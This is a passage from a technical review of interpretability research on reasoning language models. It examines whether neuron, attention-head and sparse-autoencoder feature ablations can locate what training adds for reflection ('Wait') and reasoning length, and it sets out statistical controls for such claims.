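The ablation results are mixed. In the distilled 1.5B model, silencing 5 to 10 of the new heads lowered accuracy on AMC problems from 66.2 to 59.0 per cent. Silencing heads found only in the base model's circuit lowered it more, to 53.0 per cent. In the 7B model, silencing the new heads raised the 2024 AIME score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. Park and colleagues acknowledge that not all the new heads are important for reasoning.

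*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared circuits in a similar way while studying why models lose old skills. Reinforcement learning kept 68 per cent of the heads in the base model's circuit, and supervised fine-tuning kept 52 per cent. But each circuit contains about half of the model's heads, so picking the same numbers of heads at random would retain about 51 and 46 per cent, respectively. The fine-tuned model's circuit therefore overlaps with the original only slightly more than expected by chance.

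### What would count as a new mechanism

To reflect, a model needs a signal that something may be wrong, a connection from that signal to words such as "Wait", and a strong enough tendency to write those words. Training could add any of these three, and each needs a different test.

The simplest possibility is that training only makes a model write "Wait" more often. A researcher could test this by having the base model and the reasoning model read the same text, and adding a constant to the base model's score for "Wait" until it wrote the word as often as the reasoning model. If the base model then wrote "Wait" in the same places, training would have changed only how often the word appears. If it wrote "Wait" at arbitrary sentence ends, training must also have changed where the model writes it.

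It is harder to show that training added a new signal, because the base model must be shown to lack it. Troitskii and colleagues found crosscoder features that seemed exclusive to the reasoning model, but a crosscoder can misclassify shared features as exclusive. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves separate sets of features for each model and for what they share, which makes the method better at finding exclusive ones. A convincing case would also need to show that probes can't read the signal from the base model on the same text, and that ablating it stops the reasoning model from reflecting.

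To look for a new connection, researchers could exchange parts between the base model and the distilled model, which have the same architecture. They could run the base model up to layer 10 and pass its activations to the distilled model's remaining layers. Ward and colleagues' results suggest that this combination would still backtrack. If the opposite combination, with the distilled model's early layers and the base model's later ones, did not, then the later layers would contain what training added. Exchanging single heads or MLP layers could then locate it more precisely. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) attempts a coarser transplant. It describes reasoning as a sequence of switches between a few internal states, and reports that imposing a reasoning model's dynamics on its base model improves performance on hard problems. To show that individual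 components contain the new connection, transplanting them would have to make the base model reflect more often after a mistake such as "60 − 17 = 53" than after "60 − 17 = 43".

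## How small and how specific the located sets are

Swapping components between two models can show what training added only if the addition is limited to a manageable number of components. For a small set to control reasoning length or reflection, a few hundred neurons or a few heads must produce most of the effect, and changing them must leave the model's other abilities mostly intact. A researcher who repeats the search on new texts should also find roughly the same set.

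### When single neurons are too small to measure

Mishra tested repeatability in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, using two distilled and two instruction-tuned Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Mishra measured a component's importance by how much removing it raised the loss, which is the average negative log probability of the tokens in a correct chain of thought.

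In the distilled 1.5B model, which has 250,880 neurons, the median neuron changed the loss by 0.000024. This is below 0.0001, the change that Mishra estimated rounding errors alone can cause. To test whether the rankings were repeatable, Mishra computed them on two halves of the texts and correlated the results, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means chance.

| Neurons ablated together | Correlation between rankings |
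|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

The correlation stayed above 0.8 for larger groups. Zhao and colleagues' sets of 150 to 200 neurons are therefore large enough to have a measurable joint effect, but an experiment like Mishra's could not show which neurons were responsible.

These figures describe typical neurons, though. If 200 neurons out of 250,880 had large effects, neither the median nor the correlation would change much.

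Mishra also ablated groups of 100 neurons and compared each group's effect on the loss with the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Ablating the group raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, but the sum was negative in all 50. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel. A small error in the baseline could produce the same pattern, because every effect is a difference from the same unablated loss. If rounding made that loss 0.00002 too high, the effect of each neuron and of the whole group would be 0.00002 too low, but the sum of 100 individual effects would be 0.002 too low. Repeating the test at higher numerical precision would help distinguish the two explanations.

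The findings transfer only partly to length and reflection, because Mishra measured loss on existing text, not the text the model generates. Averaging over all tokens can also hide an effect on one word. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.01 at the positions where the model predicts "Wait", and these are one token in 100. The average rises by 0.0001, which is the measurement floor.

The choice of which tokens to score can also make importance look concentrated. When Mishra scored only the final answer, one of the 336 attention heads in the distilled 1.5B model accounted for 97 per cent of the total importance score. The chain of thought already states the answer, so most heads hardly matter for repeating it. But removing 40 heads chosen by this score left accuracy 27.6 points lower than removing 40 chosen by their effect on the reasoning tokens. Many of the other heads evidently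 mattered for the reasoning itself.

### Important for reasoning or for everything

To find neurons specific to reasoning, Mishra subtracted each neuron's importance on matched non-reasoning text from its importance on reasoning. The table shows the increase in loss on reasoning tokens for the neurons that ranked highest on this difference and for those that ranked highest on reasoning importance alone.

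| Share of neurons ablated | "Reasoning-specific" neurons | Neurons most important on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

Random groups raised the loss by only 0.007 to 0.085, so both rankings found neurons that matter. Mishra concludes that protecting the reasoning-specific neurons is the worse strategy for shrinking a model.

The comparison is weaker evidence about whether reasoning-specific neurons exist. The neurons in the right-hand column were chosen for doing the most damage to reasoning, so their larger effect is expected. Judging specificity also requires the damage to other text, which is not given. A set that raises the loss by 0.42 on reasoning and 0.02 on other text would be far more specific than one that raises it by 0.70 on both. Mishra's results for attention heads are stronger evidence against a separate reasoning set,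 because the reasoning-specific ranking of heads differed from the ordinary ranking about as much as it differed from a reasoning-specific ranking computed on new data.

A small set of neurons can be unspecific. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes critical neurons that can be removed individually with little effect, but removing them all together reduces scores to zero on every task tested. Silencing such a set would also stop a reasoning model from writing "Wait", so researchers who counted only that word could mistake the set for one specific to reflection.

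### Features that respond to the vocabulary of reasoning

Learned features raise a similar problem, because a feature that separates reasoning from other text may only detect words common in reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in 22 configurations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each, they selected the 100 features whose peak activations best separated chains of thought from ordinary web text.

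For each feature, they found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages of 64 tokens. They tried several ways of doing this, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage or adding their usual context. They then measured the change in peak activation, in units of the pooled standard deviation $s$:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{inserted}} - \bar a_{\text{original}}}{s}$$

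Ma and colleagues called a feature "token-driven" if its value was 0.8 or more and "context-dependent" if its value was below 0.2. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features responded at least weakly to the inserted tokens. In the distilled Llama 8B model that Troitskii and colleagues and Ward and colleagues studied, 77 per cent of the features did so with one reasoning dataset, but only 46 per cent were token-driven. With the other dataset, the figures were 59 and 25 per cent. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest response to any way of inserting the tokens, which raises these percentages.

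To test a feature that fires on "wait" in chains of thought, a researcher might change an ordinary sentence to "The ferry wait leaves at nine and wait reaches the island before noon." If the feature's average peak activation rises from 0.5 to 4.5 and the standard deviation is 2, then $d = 2$ and the feature is token-driven. Ma and colleagues point out that steering with such a feature might still make a model write "wait" more often, even if the feature doesn't represent reflection or backtracking. But an unexpected "wait" could suggest that the writer is having second thoughts, so a response to it isn't necessarily spurious. It would be useful to also test a sentence such as "They wait for the ferry", where "wait" is an ordinary verb.

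The same test would suit Zhao and colleagues' top neuron, whose activation rises after "wait". A component that triggers the word acts at the line break before "Wait", so the researcher would have to insert a line break into ordinary text instead and see whether the component also fires there.

Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the context-dependent features by using a language model to look for ordinary text that activated each feature and paraphrased reasoning that did not activate it. A true reflection feature should remain active when "Wait, let me check that" is paraphrased as "Is that right? I'll redo the subtraction." None of the 248 features passed. Running the same procedure on features with a well-established meaning would show how hard the test is to pass.

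They also offer a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might favour single words. Suppose an activation combines a cue such as "wait", which lies along one direction, with the rest of the reasoning, which has total strength $b$ spread at random over $n$ other directions. A sparsity penalty $\lambda$ removes any component smaller than $\lambda/2$. The expected share of the spread-out part's squared length that survives is at most

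$$\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. With $\lambda = b/2$, the limit is 48 per cent for 16 directions but only 0.3 per cent for 144, because each component gets smaller as the number of directions grows. The cue survives more easily because it is concentrated in one direction. A model could therefore have a distributed signal for reflection that no single feature captures, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule this out.

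### Suppressing features that are active during reasoning

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) suppressed three features in layer 13 of the distilled Qwen 7B model. They chose the features with the highest total activation during the chain of thought and suppressed them only during that phase. Their 16 marker words and phrases include "wait" and "hmm" but also "maybe" and "let me".

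| Feature | Markers per 1,000 tokens | LaTeX per 1,000 tokens | Boxed answers kept | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.2 | −40.3 | 0% | +454% |
| 4416 | −19.4 | −35.2 | 10% | +410% |
| 8893 | −4.3 | −29.5 | 0% | +107% |

Suppressing any of the three features damaged the formatting and made the text more repetitive. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the same features support both reasoning and formatting, although the markers alone would suggest that feature 28634 inhibits reflection and feature 4416 promotes it. Some of the boxed answers may have disappeared simply because the model kept repeating itself and never reached a final answer.

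Counts per 1,000 tokens can also mislead, because the rate can fall while the total rises. If a chain of 1,000 tokens originally had 40 markers, suppressing feature 4416 would reduce the rate to about 21 per 1,000, but the chain would grow to 5,100 tokens and contain about 105 markers. Suppressing other, equally active features would show whether any of these changes is specific to the three features.

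### Behaviours that a few neurons do control

In other settings, researchers have found small sets with large effects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the MLP neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "The parents are". They took the score of the correct form minus that of the wrong one, $m$, and calculated how much of it a circuit preserves on its own:

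$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{all}}$ is measured on the intact model, $m_{\text{circuit}}$ with every neuron outside the circuit set to its average activation, and $m_{\text{none}}$ with every neuron in the model set to its average activation. A circuit of about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave a ratio close to 1. Ablating those neurons and keeping the rest gave a ratio close to 0. The attention heads stayed intact throughout, so the neurons are not the whole mechanism.

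On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues could also switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 examples by changing a single neuron's activation.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons that matter together on many prompts. Six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B promote words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing them changed the next-token probabilities by a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. The divergence was only 0.053 when the researchers kept these six neurons, plus four others that are important on many prompts, and removed all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers. Removing any one of the six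 had little effect, which the researchers describe as redundant voting.

Choosing a word after "an" and choosing "Wait" at a line break are both decisions about one token, so a few neurons could plausibly promote "Wait" too. However, a group of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3 per cent of new prompts. Shilov and colleagues also left out the last two layers because importance there seemed to be spread over more neurons. Over half of Zhao and colleagues' neurons are in the last layer of a different model. If importance is similarly spread out in that layer, a small set of neurons is less likely to account for what it does.

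*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that solves Sudoku-type puzzles. It reports that ablating the final-layer neuron or neurons for one cell lowered the score of the correct digit by 11.4, but barely affected a second cell that the model could have filled on the same board. A signal in the middle layers had already ranked the digit first, and the final-layer neuron caused the model to output it. Late neurons that promote "Wait" could have the same role in a reasoning model.

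The strongest evidence for specificity comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They located the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They ablated these neurons by replacing their activations with values from a similar problem that has a different answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain but by only 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. For arithmetic, logic and code, it fell by 32.0 points in the same domain and 3.0 points in other domains.

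The two studies selected neurons differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Mishra's. Han and colleagues compared two versions of each problem, which excludes neurons that both versions need, such as those for writing fluent text. Mishra ranked neurons by overall importance, which keeps them. Han and colleagues also used much larger models. Even if the neurons they found are specific to arithmetic, they may not be specific to reflection, because the same neurons might both perform a subtraction and check it. The tasks required only the next token, and 0.1 per cent of the neurons in models of this size is well over a thousand.

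### Sets that pass the usual control

Zeroing located neurons can affect a behaviour more than zeroing random ones, even if the located neurons carry no information about that behaviour. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 such neurons in Qwen3-0.6B using two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the correct option's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The result was similar on new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with values from other questions changed almost nothing, because those activations are nearly the same on every question. Zeroing them removed a constant signal that the later layers rely on, and there was no sign that it removed information about the answer.

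The equivalent control for reflection would record the neurons' activations at line breaks where the model next writes "So" and insert them at line breaks where it would otherwise write "Wait". If the model still wrote "Wait", these neurons would not be what distinguishes the two cases, even if zeroing them did a lot of damage.

Yavuz also tested whether the located set is the only one that works, using two-step questions in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step made the models prefer the first answer ("France") to the final answer ("Paris") in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of random neurons never did.

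Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its original answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the cut-off between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the results, so the difference is only suggestive.

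If this holds for reflection, many different sets could make a model write "Wait" at a line break where "So" is only slightly more likely. Finding one of them would not show that the model normally uses it. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about neurons linked to false answers. Suppressing them changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons. But the search had picked representatives from clusters of correlated neurons, and no neuron appeared in the results for all three question sets.

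### Compensation and the dose of an ablation

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how ablating a neuron can change the contributions of later neurons in four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the verdict, which is further evidence that a few neurons can dominate the choice of a single token.

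The researchers put every ablation on one scale. Let $a$ be the neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on a version with the opposite truth value. Setting the neuron to $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps the two. The same scale would apply to a neuron whose activation is 5 before "Wait" and 4 before "So". The table gives the dose at a position before "Wait".

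| New activation | Dose |
|---|---|
| 5 (unchanged) | 1 |
| 4.5 (halfway) | 0 |
| 4 (the value before "So") | −1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −9 |

Zero ablation therefore pushes the neuron far beyond the value it normally has before "So". Mean ablation would give a dose near −1 here, because most text does not precede "Wait", so the average would be close to 4.

For doses between −1 and 1, a later neuron's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

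$$E(\lambda) = o + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant $o$ is the part that does not depend on the ablated neuron. If $\gamma$ is negative, the later neuron is a counterweight, which opposes the earlier one even in the intact model. If $\gamma$ is positive, it is a relay, which passes the signal on. Of 81 later components, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output vectors favour or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may differ among other components.

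Counterweights can explain why ablation sometimes understates a neuron's role. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of "Wait" and a second neuron, the counterweight, subtracts 1 in response. Removing the first neuron also stops the second from subtracting, so the score drops by only 2, and it looks as if the second neuron had started adding to the score to compensate.

One of the counterweights is in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It lowered the verdict's score by 5.7 in the intact model but raised it by 8.7 at extreme doses. A last-layer neuron with an output vector related to "Wait" might likewise make the word less likely in normal use. However, no later neurons can compensate for a change in the last layer, so counterweights could not hide the effect of silencing the half of Zhao and colleagues' set that is in that layer. Ahmad and colleagues measured one answer token in one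 task, and nobody has shown that the straight-line rule holds over a long chain of thought.

### Choosing neurons that work together

Interactions between neurons also affect which set a researcher should choose. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets that make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without instructions or examples. Their neurons are single numbers in the output of attention heads, not MLP neurons. Even among the 16 neurons with the largest estimated benefit for translation, some lowered the score of the correct word. The best amount to change one neuron also depended on how much the researchers changed another.

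They therefore repeatedly adjusted the choice of neurons and the strength of each one, recalculating the effects after every change. With 64 neurons, this raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six tasks, including translation, to 87 per cent. Using the top 64 neurons from a single ranking, all with the same strength, gave 53 per cent. Four to 32 neurons were often enough. When the set was this small, spreading it over several layers worked much better than confining it to one.

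Zhao and colleagues chose their neurons with a single ranking and, in their first test, multiplied them all by the same factor. This barely changed reflection, but the result does not rule out a small set that would change it more. A search that directly optimised the probability of "Wait" might find such a set, but it might also find neurons that the model does not normally use for reflection.

A small set of neurons is not necessarily specific to the behaviour it controls. When Ernst and colleagues steered a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model towards 150 concepts, using 256 neurons for each, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80 per cent of the sets. These neurons seem to help with steering in general.

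### What a convincing localisation would need

To show that 200 neurons control reflection, a researcher would first have to repeat the selection on separate samples of text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recommends running at least three searches and keeping only what most of them find. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) adds that the search settings should vary as well as the data. If the searches return different neurons, the researcher should test whether the sets perform the same function, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits with an overlap of only 0.37 could produce equivalent outputs.

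The random sets need to match the located one in more than size and layer. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares attention heads that process images with random heads that pay a similar amount of attention to the image. For reflection neurons, the random sets could match the average activations and the lengths of the output vectors. The chance that the located neurons beat all of 20 random sets by luck is 1 in 21, barely below the usual threshold of 1 in 20. With 250 sets, it is 1 in 251. Every model needs its own control, because some models lose accuracy even when the ablated components are random. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating random heads sharply reduced a Mistral model's accuracy.

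Setting the standard of success in advance also helps. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) required an effect to be at least twice its standard deviation and at least twice the effect of a matched random set. The components that seemed to produce a model's explanations of its own decisions met neither requirement, with ratios of 0.57 and 1.85.

Setting the activations to zero is less informative than swapping them between line breaks before "Wait" and line breaks before "So" would be, in both directions and at several strengths. Testing subsets of the 200 located neurons, and sets that exclude them, would show whether these 200 are necessary or just one of many sets that work.

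Finally, a judge should count reflection however it is worded, and the model should still do arithmetic, format its answers and predict ordinary text about as well as it did before the neurons were changed. Even if the neurons pass these tests, they might only control how often the model writes reflective text. If they also control when it checks its work, changing them should affect reflection more after a mistake than after a correct step.
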